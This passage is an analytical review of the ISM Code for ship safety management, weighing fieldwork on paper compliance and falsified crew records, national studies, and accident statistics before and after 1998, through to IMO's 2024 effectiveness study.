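The experts did not trust these replies, which were far more positive than their own experience of the Code had led them to expect. They found signs of copying or direction in more than 250 of the seafarers' forms, but removing them left the results just as positive. Shipping companies had distributed and collected some of the forms in batches, and the questionnaire was available only in English. The group concluded that people who had benefited from the Code had been the keenest to reply. Its survey therefore showed that the Code could work in companies that supported it, but not how many such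 companies there were.

Some of the critical answers are more informative because they came from this sympathetic sample. Almost a quarter of the companies had noticed no major benefit. Most wanted less paperwork, and their first suggestion for improving the Code was to involve seafarers in writing the manuals. Money was apparently not the main difficulty. Companies had spent an average of about $9,000 per ship on setting up their systems and $4,000 to $4,500 a year on running them, which is little for a merchant ship. But most had not added crew, so the existing crew had to do the extra work.

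The group recommended sending researchers into the field to capture the views of people who did not support the Code.

### Seven weeks on four tankers

Between 2006 and 2009, Bhattacharya, a former ship's master and manager, studied two tanker companies with offices in Europe and good reputations. Port inspectors detained their ships much less often than average, and both companies carried cargoes for oil companies such as BP and Shell. He read their manuals and correspondence and interviewed 20 managers for about an hour each. He then spent 49 days at sea on four of their ships, where he interviewed 67 seafarers for about 90 minutes each and kept a diary of what he saw them do. His thesis, *The Impact of the ISM Code on the Management of Occupational Health* (2009), concentrated on risk assessment, incident reporting and audits.

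On paper, both companies did what the Code required. They had valid certificates, detailed procedures and regular audits. One had two designated persons ashore, who were also senior managers, with two assistants. The other had one designated person, who worked only on audits and certificates.

The managers thought their procedures were sound and that accidents happened because seafarers ignored them. One said that he or she had traced every accident to human error and failure to follow the written procedures. The managers could not see what happened on a ship at sea, and its crew changed completely every few months, so they wanted everyone to follow the same instructions. One company had senior officers watch their juniors at work, compare what the juniors did with the procedures, and send the results ashore.

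The seafarers unanimously dismissed the system. They said that skill and experience kept them safe and that they filled in checklists mostly out of habit. A chief officer complained that the manual listed the checks to make before cleaning a tank, which everyone knew, but did not help when something went wrong. An engineer said the manuals were "best left on those shelves". The manuals also lacked detail about each ship, because each company had written one set of procedures for its whole fleet.

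But the crews did not object to all written instructions. On one ship the engineers used a manual that was older than the current managers' contract. It had diagrams of the ship's own pipes and machinery, a list of what had gone wrong in earlier jobs, and step-by-step instructions. The engineers updated it themselves. The manual was close to what companies were supposed to produce under the Code, but it was not part of the company's official system.

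Officers spent several hours a week on the official forms, often in the evening or while on watch. They sometimes completed checklists long after the job or invented the entries. Bhattacharya watched a second officer fill in the planning forms for a voyage that had already ended, which took the officer's attention away from keeping watch.

The company auditors were unlikely to discover this. One, who was also the company's safety manager, told Bhattacharya, "Checking documentation is in fact the only thing I do." Another manager said good paperwork reflected a well-run ship. Auditors cross-checked logbooks and questioned officers about inaccuracies, which would have taught officers to make their records consistent.

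Both companies had a written no-blame policy for incidents, but their reporting forms included questions about whether someone had ignored regulations or divided their attention between tasks. The suggested root causes included lack of ability and failure to follow rules. Many managers admitted looking for the person at fault. A designated person thought it "too idealistic" to do otherwise, since someone who had made a mistake might repeat it.

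Crews responded by reporting only what they could not hide. A chief officer said his ship reported only injuries and damage to the ship or jetty, because a report would give the office "a lot of ammunition to attack us". Fear of blame was the most common finding on all four ships, whatever the seafarers' rank or nationality. It was worst among ratings, the seafarers below officer rank. Managers noticed that ratings said nothing at safety meetings and put this down to poor English, lack of training or national character. The ratings told Bhattacharya that they kept quiet on purpose, because they could lose their next contract over a bad remark in an appraisal.

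Bhattacharya concluded that the Code had effectively failed in both companies, and he blamed short contracts, weak trade unions and a lack of trust between ship and office. His evidence about reporting and records is very strong, because he saw the records being made and heard the same fear on every ship. It is harder to establish that the Code failed, because these ships had good safety records and he had no similar company without the Code to compare them with. He also accepted the seafarers' view of their own skill rather readily. Experienced people do skip steps, and checklists are partly meant to catch steps they wrongly believe they have done.

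Two companies cannot represent the whole industry either. But these two were well above average, so crews probably did not report more freely in companies that cared less about safety.

### How a safety system turns into paperwork

Paper compliance in these companies arose from a series of choices that each made some sense to the person making them. Nobody set out to produce false records. The managers wanted safe ships, and most of the seafarers were trying to do a difficult job well.

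The reliance on paperwork begins with distance from the work. A manager in an office cannot watch a crew prepare to enter a tank, but can read the permit they signed. An auditor who visits for a day also sees little of the work, and needs evidence to support each finding. A missing signature is easier to document than careful work, which may leave no record. A classification society's auditor told Anderson that he was checking ships as he might check a chocolate factory, where following the quality system "doesn't mean the chocolate tastes good".

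The number of forms then grows, because after an incident the company has to show that it has taken corrective action. A new checklist is quick to produce, visible to an auditor, and much cheaper than redesigning the equipment or adding a sailor. Few managers will want to remove a form later, because they would have to explain the removal if a similar accident happened. Auditors can also add forms. One ship manager told Anderson that after five years his company's system was becoming top-heavy, mainly because of auditors' requests.

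Lawyers and insurers give a cautious company another reason to document everything it can. When the tanker Torepo ran aground in 1997, the cargo owners claimed in court that its echo sounder was defective. The shipowner could produce a dry-dock report and a classification society's certificate showing that the echo sounder had recently been overhauled and had no outstanding repairs.

More documents do not always mean more protection, however. In July 1998 a fire destroyed the car carrier Eurasian Dream and her cargo in Sharjah. The Code did not yet apply to her, but her managers had put their standard manuals on board. The captain had never sailed on a car carrier, and the company had told him by letter to read everything on the ship. That included about a hundred technical manuals, and the company's own manuals alone would have taken two to three weeks to read. The emergency manual described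 fires on other types of ship and omitted the gas-tight doors that could have contained this fire. A short manual written for the ship would have served both the captain and the company better. The judge held that the ship was unseaworthy, partly because of the documentation on board, and the cargo owners won.

Many of the forms fall due in port, where the crew is busiest handling cargo, taking on fuel and dealing with inspectors. An Indian chief officer told Anderson that because of fast turnarounds he wrote plans for work that never existed and then reported it as done. Once officers have signed a few false forms without consequence, they find it easier to sign more.

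Honest reporting could still correct the system, but crews have little reason to risk it. Someone who reports a near miss takes a personal risk for a benefit that mostly goes to other people, perhaps on other ships. Bhattacharya cites a study of 627 seafarers on car carriers, 96% of whom worked on fixed short-term contracts. Reports also often lead to nothing. Only 54% of the seafarers in Anderson's survey said the company always told the ship what it had done about an accident, and 36% said someone always checked whether the remedy had worked.

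Meanwhile, office staff see complete forms and few reports of trouble. When an accident happens, investigators compare the crew's actions with the manual and nearly always find a difference. Suppose a job falls under 100 written instructions, and a careful crew follows each one 99% of the time. The chance that they break at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, even if the job goes well. With enough procedures, a manager can attribute almost any accident to non-compliance and respond with more training, checks and forms.

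Records of working hours are probably the clearest example. International rules require seafarers to have at least ten hours' rest in any 24 hours and 77 hours in any seven days, and to keep a record. On a ship with too few officers, that much rest may be impossible in a busy week. An honest record could cause trouble with a port inspector and the company, so the officer changes the figures. This protects the ship from detention but hides the evidence that it needs another officer. A passenger ship officer told Anderson that the records on his ship were "a joke". Two decades later, the World Maritime University study *A Culture of Adjustment* (2020) found that falsifying records was widespread.

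### Finland, Greece and Korea

Other studies found more benefit from the Code. In 2008 and 2009 researchers from the University of Turku interviewed 94 people in Finnish shipping, including 62 seafarers, 14 managers and 12 government inspectors. *Evaluation of the Ism Code in the Finnish Shipping Companies*, by Lappalainen, Kuronen and Tapaninen, describes how they asked each group matching questions so that they could compare, for example, the support managers said they gave with the support crews said they received.

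The interviewees believed that the Code had made shipping safer and people more aware of safety. A summary of the project by the University of Turku (2015) adds that senior managers had come to treat safety as one of the business's values, and that crews worked more safely than before the Code. One inspector expected a safety culture to develop, but thought it would take time.

The Finnish companies had trouble with the same parts of the Code as Bhattacharya's tanker companies. Lappalainen and colleagues found that people struggled most with continuous improvement, which depends on crews reporting incidents and companies acting on them. Interviewees also complained of too much bureaucracy and inconsistent interpretation of the Code. Few companies measured their own safety with numbers. Managers said their company compared well with others, but they had no particular method for making the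 comparison.

Finland may have been an easier place to make the Code work. Nearly all the interviewees were Finnish citizens and almost all the managers had been to sea, so managers and crews shared a language and some experience. The crews Bhattacharya studied came from eastern Europe, the Far East and OECD countries and worked for managers they seldom met. But because he spent time on board, he could see false records that an interviewee might not mention. The Finnish study relied on what people chose to say, so it is better evidence that attitudes had improved than that records were honest.

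Better contact between ship and shore is probably the most widely reported benefit. In IMO's 2005 survey, 86% of seafarers thought the Code had improved it, and companies ranked it as the most positive effect. This is believable even in such a friendly sample, because the Code gave captains a named person to call and a formal way to ask for repairs, which Townsend's captains had lacked when they asked for door lights. A captain told Anderson that, properly used, the system "puts the pressure back on the office", since managers had to be seen to put things right.

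In a survey of Greek shipping companies, those that also held ISO quality certificates reported better results from the Code. Experience with one management system may well make another easier to run, and better-run companies were probably more inclined to seek a voluntary certificate. All the companies were judging their own performance.

A Korean study came closer to having a comparison group, because the Code applied to the ocean-going ships in it but not to the domestic ships. *A study on the effectiveness of the ISM Code* (Jung, 2017) analysed 208 seafarers' answers to 43 questions about safety culture. Crews on ocean-going ships gave significantly higher scores on five of seven scales: the organization's commitment to safety, managers' involvement, reporting, learning and rewards. Scores for communication and for how much power employees felt they had did not differ significantly.

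The Code may not fully explain the five higher scores, because ocean-going ships also face inspection in foreign ports and may have larger owners and better-trained officers. The two scales that showed no difference fit what Bhattacharya saw. A company can set up a reporting system and show commitment by issuing policies and holding meetings, but these steps alone do not make a junior sailor feel able to contradict a superintendent.

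### Why the oil companies did their own checks

A maritime lecturer asked Anderson why oil companies still inspected the tankers they hired if safety management systems worked. Oil companies have a strong interest in whether the systems work, because they can lose a great deal of money and public goodwill after a spill, even if someone else owns the ship.

Every legal tanker has the certificates the Code requires, so an oil company cannot use them to tell a good operator from one that barely passes. The Oil Companies International Marine Forum, an industry association, had run a shared database of tanker inspections since 1993. In 2004 it added a scheme called Tanker Management and Self Assessment. A tanker operator grades its own management on a series of subjects, using four levels of increasing difficulty, and shares the results with oil companies that may want to hire its ships. The oil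 companies can then send people to check the grades.

This differs from an ISM audit in two ways. The grades go beyond pass and fail, so a company that already complies with the Code has a reason to improve. The oil company is also a customer and can refuse a ship merely because it has doubts, which an ISM auditor cannot do. An Indian chief officer on a gas carrier told Anderson that commercial pressure had done more than the Code to make his ship safe. In one year the ship had about eight inspections by oil companies and terminals, and three by port states.

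The scheme suggests that the most demanding customers regarded a valid certificate as a minimum. The Code still had value, because the oil companies' scheme built on the management systems that the Code had already made compulsory. But a good record among tankers may owe as much to the customers as to the Code, which makes it harder to judge the Code's effect from accident figures. The scheme also leaves out much of the world fleet, and the owner of an old general cargo ship may have customers who care only about the price.

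Paper compliance also persisted where customers were stricter. Both companies Bhattacharya studied were carrying oil for major companies when he found officers inventing checklist entries. An operator that must satisfy a flag state, several port states and half a dozen oil companies needs more records, and the same officers have to produce them.

### Where the system worked

Anderson found a few companies whose crews seemed to use the system willingly. One ran ten chemical tankers from northern Europe with all-Filipino crews. Before 1998 it had an unusually bad record of accidents and insurance claims. Its managers calculated that it was losing about $2.5 million a year, probably unnecessarily, and set out to save $750,000 in the first year. They saved $1 million, and beat their targets in the following years too.

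The company first put a young captain in charge of the system, and he worked closely with the chief executive. He drafted the manuals with a captain and a chief engineer from the fleet, and sent the drafts to the ships for correction. The company then brought its captains and chief engineers ashore in turn to train as auditors, and sent them back to teach their crews. It offered seafarers better terms and benefits for their families, and tried to keep the same people on the same ship. Managers answered every report of a near miss and publicly thanked the person who sent it. Reports of near misses became common while accidents fell almost to zero, and nearly all the seafarers stayed with the company.

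A ferry operator with a small office took a similar approach. The team writing its manual included a captain and a chief engineer, and they sailed on the ships to discuss each chapter with the crew before finishing it. In nearly three years, staff proposed more than 400 changes, and the designated person considered over 95% of them sensible. He had been a captain himself and still sometimes took command of one of the ships. The captains and chief engineers told him that this made it easier to report problems, because he understood what they were talking about. Even so, he admitted that not everyone had accepted the system.

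These accounts come from the companies themselves, and both companies changed so much at once that nobody can tell which measure mattered most. The tanker company had also started from such a bad year or two that some improvement was likely anyway. But the two companies took much the same measures, which correspond closely to what had gone wrong on the ships Bhattacharya studied. Senior managers took part, and the people who used the procedures helped to write them. Those who reported a problem got an answer and, at the tanker company, could also expect to keep their jobs.

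The ISM Code does not require a company to consult its crew about the manual or to employ them beyond a single contract. A company can buy a standard manual, hire a new crew through an agency for each contract and still pass its audits if its records are in order.

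## Did accidents fall after 1998? The statistical evidence

Interviews and voyages can show how a company runs its safety management system, but not whether fewer ships sink, so researchers have used accident statistics to study that. Ship losses have fallen a great deal since the early 1990s. The ISM Code's contribution is much harder to measure, because many other things changed in the same years and the accident figures are unreliable.

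### Fewer lost ships, about as many casualties

IMO's *Study on the effectiveness and effective implementation of the International Safety Management (ISM) Code* (2024) gives the best-known figures. The world fleet lost 26 ships of over 100 gross tons in 2023, a record low, compared with some 200 a year thirty years earlier. The 2023 figure comes from the insurer Allianz's annual review of shipping losses.

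That figure is out of date. Allianz Commercial's *Safety and Shipping Review 2026* (2026) puts losses in 2023 at 56. Its data supplier, Lloyd's List Intelligence, changed its methods in 2025 and found many losses it had missed, particularly of non-merchant ships and ships that do not trade internationally.

| Year | Earlier count | Count in the 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 65 | 99 |
| 2021 | 54 | 91 |
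| 2023 | 26 | 56 |

The revision affects the whole decade. The previous edition counted 681 losses in ten years, according to IIMS's *Allianz Safety and Shipping Review 2025* (2025), a summary by a marine surveyors' institute. The new edition counts 862 in the last nine of those years alone. Losses still fell, from an average of 111 a year in 2016–2020 to 70 a year in 2021–2025. The latest figures, 79 for 2024 and 43 for 2025, may still rise as late confirmations come in.

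The fleet also grew, so the risk to each ship fell faster than the number of losses. Allianz (2022) estimated the fleet at some 80,000 ships in the early 1990s and 130,000 in 2022. On those figures, the yearly loss rate fell from 2.5 to about 0.54 per 1,000 ships. The count for the 1990s used the old method and probably missed some losses too, so the true fall may be larger.

Not all of these ships had to follow the Code. It applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tons or more on international voyages, and 141 of the 905 vessels lost since 2016 were fishing vessels. Losses of ships above 500 gross tons fell from 104 in 2016 to 31 in 2025, but these figures include some ships that traded only within one country.

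Much of the fall also came long after the Code took effect. In Allianz's older series, losses dropped from 127 in 2012 to 54 in 2021. By 2012, every shipping company under the Code had been running a safety management system for about ten years or more. Such systems may take years to work well, but a longer delay leaves more time for other changes to have caused the fall.

Reported casualties, which include groundings, fires and engine failures that a ship survives, show less improvement than ship losses. According to IMO's study, they rose by 6%, from 2,773 in 2014 to 2,951 in 2023. They then rose to 3,353 in 2024 and fell to 2,818 in 2025. If the fleet grew steadily between Allianz's two estimates, it gained about 16% from 2014 to 2023, and casualties per ship fell by about 8%. Similarly, according to *A validation study of ISM Code's continual effectiveness* (Mok, D'agostini and Ryoo,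 2023), Lloyd's List Intelligence found that the casualty rate per ship hardly changed from 2012 to 2020, while losses fell by 56%.

The number of reported casualties is a weaker measure of danger than one might expect. Machinery failures made up 45% of the casualties since 2016 but caused only 83 of the 905 losses, so the total depends heavily on events that rarely sink a ship. It also depends on reporting. The waters around the British Isles had 104 reported casualties for every ship lost, while the seas around southern China, Indonesia and the Philippines had 10. Better rescue and repair services may explain part of that gap, but the main reason is probably that minor incidents near Britain are much more likely to be recorded in the database. Crews are also expected to report more under the Code, so if it worked, reported casualties could rise while ships became safer.

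Deaths are harder to overlook than engine failures. An InterManager analysis cited in IMO's study found no noticeable decrease between 2013 and 2023 in injuries and deaths from trips and falls, in enclosed spaces and in lifeboat accidents. A safety management system should be good at controlling these hazards through entry permits, drills and safe working procedures. The data start fifteen years after the Code became mandatory, so they can't show whether deaths fell at first. But they suggest that the continuous improvement the Code requires has not extended to some of the most familiar causes of death on ships.

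In 2008 the International Union of Marine Insurance reported a more extreme version of the same contrast. According to Bhattacharya, it found that total losses had declined since 1998 while serious losses, such as those from collisions, had more than quadrupled. Ships are unlikely to have become four times as dangerous in ten years. Higher repair costs, busier ships and more complete reporting could each explain part of the increase. Some ships that would once have sunk may also have survived with heavy damage and been counted as serious losses instead, but total losses are too rare for this to explain much of the increase.

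### Greek ships before and after the Code

The most cited study in the Code's favour looks at the causes of accidents instead of accident totals. Tzannatos and Kokotos (2009), in *Analysis of accidents in Greek shipping during the pre- and post-ISM period*, used the Hellenic Coast Guard's formal investigations of accidents to Greek-flag ships from 1993 to 2006. After removing small ships and unreliable records, they had 268 accidents. For each, they recorded whether investigators had held a person ultimately responsible, the ship's type, size and age, the place, the kind of accident and whether it happened before or after the Code. A computer program then searched for the factor that best separated human-error accidents from the rest, split the data by that factor and repeated the search within each part.

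The date of an accident best separated those caused by human error from the rest. Human error accounted for 63.9% of accidents before mid-1998 and 51.7% afterwards. Among tankers and ro-ro passenger ships the share fell from 84% to 55%, while among all other ships it barely changed, from 49.3% to 48.7%. Tzannatos and Kokotos concluded that the Code was an effective safety measure.

A fall in the share of accidents caused by human error does not prove that crews made fewer errors. Suppose there were 100 accidents before the Code, 64 from human error and 36 from other causes. The share would fall to 52% if human-error accidents dropped by nearly 40%, to 39, and the others stayed at 36. It would also fall to 52% if human-error accidents stayed at 64 and the others rose to 59, which would bring the total to 123.

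Converting the Greek study's percentages back into approximate counts gives 76 human-error accidents before mid-1998 and 77 afterwards, while accidents from other causes rose from 43 to 72. The first period lasted five and a half years and the second eight and a half, so human-error accidents fell from about 14 to 9 per year, and the others rose only slightly, from about 8 to 8.5. These annual figures support the Code better than the share of accidents caused by human error does. They would be much weaker evidence if the Greek-flag fleet had shrunk, and the study does not relate accidents to the number of ships.

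The finding is also fragile. The *p*-value was 0.045, so if nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 22 comparisons. Reclassifying one accident from before 1998 would raise the *p*-value to about 0.06, above the usual limit of 0.05. Classifying accidents involves judgement, and the "non-human" group included accidents whose cause investigators could not identify. A few more such accidents after 1998 would have lowered the share attributed to human error even if nothing had changed on board.

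The difference between ship types also makes it harder to credit the Code with the improvement. Bulk carriers had to comply on the same day as tankers and passenger ships, yet they made up well over half of the group that hardly changed. Something particular to tankers and ferries may therefore have caused the improvement. Bhattacharya objected that the study had ignored freight markets and the oil companies' inspections of tankers. Ferries had new rules on doors and stability after the Herald and Estonia disasters. The 84% figure is also based on only about 50 accidents, so it may have been unusually high by chance and likely to fall anyway.

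Kokotos later examined accidents off the Greek coast from 1995 to 2011. According to Mok and colleagues, this study again found a significant reduction in accidents caused by people, but Kokotos concluded that the Code had not worked satisfactorily.

### Korean ships and the world fleet

Mok and colleagues covered a longer period and compared numbers of accidents rather than shares. They divided Korean accident records from 1989 to 2020 into four eight-year periods. They left out engine failures, which merchant ships and fishing boats had recorded differently. Merchant ships had a weighted average of 143 accidents a year before the Code, and 133, 124 and 127 in the later periods. The differences were not statistically significant.

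Mok and colleagues then compared these merchant ships with Korean fishing boats, which are exempt from the Code, and found that the merchant ships' accident trend was significantly better. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because fishing boats do different work and changes in the Korean fishing industry could have affected their accidents. The test also exaggerated the certainty of the result, because they sorted each fleet's figures within each period from highest to lowest before pairing them. Bad years for one fleet were therefore always matched with bad years for the other, which made the gap between the fleets look steadier than it was.

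An earlier Korean study by Noh and Kim (2006), which Mok and colleagues also summarize, compared ships under the Code with ships outside it. Casualties among ships under the Code fell by 12.1% over seven years from 1998.

The world fleet did better than the Korean one. In IMO's own database, serious and very serious casualties fell in each period after 1997–2004, even when Mok and colleagues adjusted for the growth of the fleet. But comparable records begin only in 1997, so they contain almost nothing from before the Code, and governments did not have to report such accidents until 2010. Korean accidents rose by 57% between 1997–2004 and 2013–2020, while those of the world fleet fell by 34%. Much of the Korean rise came from accidents graded "less serious", which increased from 665 in 2005–2012 to 1,051 in 2013–2020. The rise is hard to reconcile with the nearly flat averages in the first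 test, unless the weighting explains the difference. Either way, accidents rose in one fleet and fell in the other under the same Code, so national conditions and reporting habits must have strongly influenced the figures.

Research on other industries has not settled the question. In 2011 Matthew Thomas reviewed safety management systems in shipping and several other industries for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau. IMO's study lists his review among those that reached no firm conclusion about the Code's specific benefits. Thomas found that such a system works to the extent that everyone involved puts effort into it, which fits what Anderson saw at the companies whose crews used the system willingly. That condition also makes the claim hard to disprove, because whenever accidents do not fall, someone can reply that the company did not try hard enough.

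### What else changed

According to The Maritime Executive's *2025 claims data shows that shipping has come a long way* (2026), Allianz attributes the fall in losses to stronger regulation, better ship design, electronic charts and better risk management, which includes international training standards and the ISM Code. Some of these explanations can be checked roughly against the figures.

Port state control is the most serious rival explanation for any fall in accidents. European countries had coordinated their inspections since 1982, but most other regions began to do so within a few years of the Code. Asian and Pacific countries began in 1994, when the United States also stepped up its checks on foreign ships. Agreements for the Caribbean, the Mediterranean, the Indian Ocean and the Black Sea followed between 1996 and 2000. The risk of detention gave owners a new reason to repair their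 ships, with or without a safety management system. In a master's dissertation that compared ISM audit records with port inspection records, Lee (2016) found that audits improved the results of later inspections, mostly over the longer term, and that inspections improved the results of later audits in a few areas such as maintenance.

Double hulls may explain a good part of the improvement in oil pollution, but very little of the fall in ship losses. IMO began to phase out single-hull tankers in the 1990s, and a second hull can prevent a spill or keep a damaged tanker afloat. However, tankers of all kinds, including those carrying chemicals and gas, account for fewer than one in ten of the ships lost since 2016.

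Better navigation has probably helped. Satellite positioning became widely available to ships in the 1990s, and electronic charts became compulsory on most large ships between 2012 and 2018. These should mainly prevent groundings, and losses from groundings fell from 116 in 2016–2020 to 53 in 2021–2025, a bigger drop than for losses as a whole. Losses from collisions stayed at 23, which would fit with charts being responsible, since they show rocks better than they show what other ships will do. But losses from fire also fell by nearly half, which charts cannot explain.

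Younger ships are a poor explanation for the recent decline in losses, because losses fell while the world fleet got older. The fleet's average age rose to 23 years in 2025. Old ships are certainly more dangerous, and Allianz Commercial's *Safety and Shipping Review 2025* (2025) gives an average age of 29 for the ships lost over the previous ten years.

Freight markets also affect accidents, because owners work their ships harder and postpone repairs when earnings are high. Changes in reporting can distort the figures too. The revision of Allianz's figures more than doubled the recorded losses for one year, although no more ships had sunk. Crews' fear of reporting, which Bhattacharya found on all four ships he studied, lowers the casualty count.

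### Two starting dates

The Code became mandatory for tankers, bulk carriers and passenger ships in July 1998, but for container and general cargo ships only in July 2002. Researchers can compare the two groups over those four years to separate the Code's effect on accidents from most other possible causes.

Let *E* be the casualty rate of the early group and *L* that of the late group. Period 1 is the four years before July 1998 and period 2 the four years after. The Code's effect is then

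(*E*₂ − *E*₁) − (*L*₂ − *L*₁).

Suppose the early group's rate fell from 30 casualties per 1,000 ships to 24, while the late group's fell from 30 to 27. The late group had no new duty under the Code, so its fall of 3 must come from other causes, such as satellite navigation or stricter port inspections. If those causes affected both groups equally, the Code accounts for the remaining 3 of the early group's fall of 6. The late group should also show its own extra fall after July 2002, when the Code began to apply to it, which provides a second test.

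The method would still have problems. Some changes other than the Code affected only the early group, such as the single-hull phase-out for tankers and the new structural rules for bulk carriers in July 1999. From July 2002, the same date the late group had to comply with the Code, new ships had to carry transmitters that broadcast their position. The comparison should exclude European ferries because the EU applied the Code to them early. A company that owned both tankers and container ships may also have put all of them under its new system in 1998, which would make the two groups more alike and the Code's effect look smaller than it was.

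*Does ratification matter and do major conventions improve safety and decrease pollution* (Knapp and Franses, 2009) came closest to this comparison and provides the strongest statistical evidence that the Code worked. It uses monthly figures on 50,367 casualties from 1977 to 2007 to estimate how the casualty rate changed when each new rule took effect. Its regressions control for the average age and size of ships, freight earnings, port detentions, the season and the casualties of the previous two months. For all ships together, it estimates that the Code was followed by an immediate fall of roughly 21% in both very serious and serious casualties and 30% in less serious ones, all significant at the 5% level.

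They also ran the model for each type of ship, using the date the Code took effect for that type. The percentages below are converted from their coefficients.

| Ship type | Code applied from | Change in casualties | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry bulk carriers | July 1998 | −32% | At the 10% level only |
| Tankers | July 1998 | −14% | Not significant |
| Passenger ships | July 1998 | +17% | Not significant |
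| General cargo ships | July 2002 | −11% | At the 10% level only |
| Container ships | July 2002 | −15% | Not significant |

Four of the five estimates suggest a fall, but none is significant at the 5% level. The pattern is also nearly the opposite of the Greek one, in which Tzannatos and Kokotos found all the improvement in tankers and passenger ships. Knapp and Franses found no reliable effect for those ships. The Greek study measured the share of accidents attributed to human error, while Knapp and Franses measured all casualties, so both could be right, but together they do not show clearly which ships the Code helped.

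With this model, it is hard to separate the effects of rules introduced together. New rules on life-saving equipment and fire testing took effect on the same day in July 1998 as the Code, and a simple before-and-after indicator cannot distinguish their effects. A separate model, which leaves out the Code, estimates that the list of countries meeting IMO's training standards, first published in 2000, reduced very serious casualties by about 22%. The estimated effect of the Code may include some of the effect of the list, and vice versa.

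Very serious and serious casualties had also begun to fall after the Code was adopted in 1993 but before it became mandatory. Companies may have been preparing early, or something else may already have been reducing accidents. The model even links the 1999 rules on bulk carrier safety to a rise of about 40% in serious casualties for all ships. Knapp and Franses suggest that such results appear because governments legislate after disasters, when accidents are still frequent, in which case the timing of a rule can affect the estimate as much as the rule itself.

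Knapp and Franses compared each type of ship with its own past. No published study seems to have subtracted the change in the late group from the change in the early group. Noh and Kim took a similar approach, using exempt ships as a comparison, but those ships may have differed from the others in size and trade. Knapp and Franses's monthly figures, sorted by ship type and running from well before 1998 to well after 2002, would be enough to try comparing the early and late groups this way.

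## IMO's own study of the Code and the revision that followed, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Norway proposed that IMO review the ISM Code and its guidelines. The IMO Secretariat commissioned a study that year to help governments decide what to change. A panel of four experts completed it: Michelle Grech of the Australian Maritime Safety Authority, two professors from Norwegian institutions and a Swedish accident investigator. IMO published their report in September 2024 with a note that it did not represent the views of the Secretariat or of any member state.

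The panel looked at how companies, auditors and port inspectors apply the Code, and at what goes wrong when they do. It did not try to estimate how many accidents the Code had prevented.

### Who answered

The panel invited 51 people to interviews, and 30 agreed. Thirteen were from shipping companies or their associations, seven from flag states, four from port inspection authorities and three from seafarers' organizations. The other three came from a recognized organization, a firm that vets ships for charterers and a consultancy. Seventeen of the 30 were in Europe. Four more recognized organizations answered in writing.

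The report gives most interview results by group, in phrases such as "most groups" or "half of the stakeholder groups". There were only six or seven groups, so "half" may mean three, and a group of one or two people counts as much as the group of thirteen from the companies.

The survey of seafarers is also weaker evidence than its size suggests. It drew 1,501 replies from working seafarers, but the panel analysed only one open question, which asked what in the Code needed improvement, and only 273 people answered it. A third of them were captains, and hardly any were ratings. Among those who answered, 125 described problems with how safety management systems work on board, and about 75 complained of too much paperwork.

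The panel writes in its recommendations that 45.8% of survey respondents identified such problems. That is 125 out of 273, but only 8% of everyone who took part. Neither figure shows how common the problems are, because people were asked only about faults and the views of the other 1,228 are unknown. IMO's 2005 survey had the opposite bias, because companies handed out and collected some of the forms. The comments are still useful as descriptions of what goes wrong.

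### Sixty-five accident reports

The panel also read 65 investigation reports on accidents since 2010 and found that the safety management system had contributed to 53 of them (82%). But it had selected nearly all the reports by searching IMO's casualty database for entries that contained "International Safety Management" or "Safety Management System", and an investigator who thought the system irrelevant would have had little reason to use either phrase. The 82% therefore can't be used to estimate how often the system contributes to accidents in general.

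The reports are better evidence of how systems fail. In 26 of the 65 accidents, someone had not followed a written procedure, while in 11 there was no written procedure to follow. This difference is a reason to doubt that writing more procedures would help much.

The panel's figure of 94% for reports that described an incomplete or not fully implemented system is probably too high. It matches the sum of two categories, with 31 and 30 reports, and would be right only if no report belonged to both. The categories in the panel's table add up to 124 for 65 reports, so overlap was common.

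The panel's analysts then judged whether an inspection before the accident could have revealed the fault. They answered yes for 37 reports and "maybe" or "probably" for 13, a total of 50, or 77%. In one case, officers logged every day that the bridge alarm, which sounds if the officer on watch stops responding, was switched on. The key was always left in the alarm, against company rules, so anyone could have turned it off. An inspector would have found the problem quickly by asking where the key was.

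Such judgements are easier after an accident, when the analyst knows what to look for. An inspector with a few hours on board has to choose among hundreds of possible questions. The analysts, both former seafarers with long experience of casualty work, acknowledged that someone else might have reached different conclusions. They also had no comparison group of ships without accidents. If many of those ships also leave the key in the alarm, an inspector who found it there could not have used it to identify which ship was about to have an accident. Still, the 37 firm answers suggest that anyone who looked past the documents could have seen many of the faults.

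### Strict auditors or bad ships

Five recognized organizations and one flag state told the panel how many of their audits from 2019 to 2023 had found at least one non-conformity. The panel withheld the organizations' names.

| Source of data | Company audits | With a non-conformity | Ship audits | With a non-conformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organization A | 3,980 | 9.1% | 18,800 | 9.2% |
| Organization B | 895 | 50.1% | 7,715 | 45.8% |
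| Organization C | 3,585 | 19.2% | 14,641 | 22.5% |
| Organization D | 2,617 | 21.4% | 8,090 | 20.3% |
| Organization F | 5,063 | 26.1% | 21,696 | 24.2% |
| One flag state, using eight organizations | 1,794 | 30.2% | 5,579 | 25.1% |

With this many audits, chance cannot explain why B found non-conformities five times as often as A. B may have worse clients, or its auditors may be stricter or spend longer on board. The two may also grade their findings differently. The panel left out "observations", remarks that fall short of a non-conformity, so an organization that records small faults as observations would appear to have clients with fewer faults.

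If A's ships were no better than C's, A's auditors missed or downgraded faults in about 2,500 ship audits over the five years, but if A has excellent clients, nothing is wrong. Port inspection records could help show which is true, because ships with worse systems should be detained more often whoever audits them. The panel could not make this comparison because most of the data did not identify individual ships, for confidentiality. A flag state that uses several of these organizations could make it, because it knows which ships each one audits.

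The interviews offer some evidence that audits are uneven. One company representative said that ships and offices had passed flag state audits with no findings, and that port inspectors or an oil company had found 20 faults a few weeks later. A flag state official said they had "yet to see" a recognized organization raise a major non-conformity. That cannot be typical, because five organizations recorded 1,649 major non-conformities in five years. However, these made up only about 6% of all non-conformities found on ships and 3% of those found in offices.

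Auditors also find some kinds of fault much more readily than others. Maintenance accounted for 32% of the non-conformities on ships, while the master's overriding authority accounted for only 5 of the 15,430 non-conformities from the three organizations that supplied such detail. Yet several captains and others told the panel that this authority existed mostly on paper and that the office overruled it for commercial reasons. Auditors can see poor maintenance for themselves, but a captain who gave in to pressure from the office is unlikely to tell an auditor hired by that office.

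### Fewer deficiencies in port, more detentions

The panel used port inspection records from the Tokyo Memorandum of Understanding, under which 22 Asian and Pacific authorities coordinate their inspections. The number of inspections that found a deficiency related to the ISM Code fell from 2,329 in 2013 to 1,190 in 2023. Over the same period, the share of these ships that inspectors detained rose from 24.8% to 37.6%. The last column of the table below is calculated from the panel's figures.

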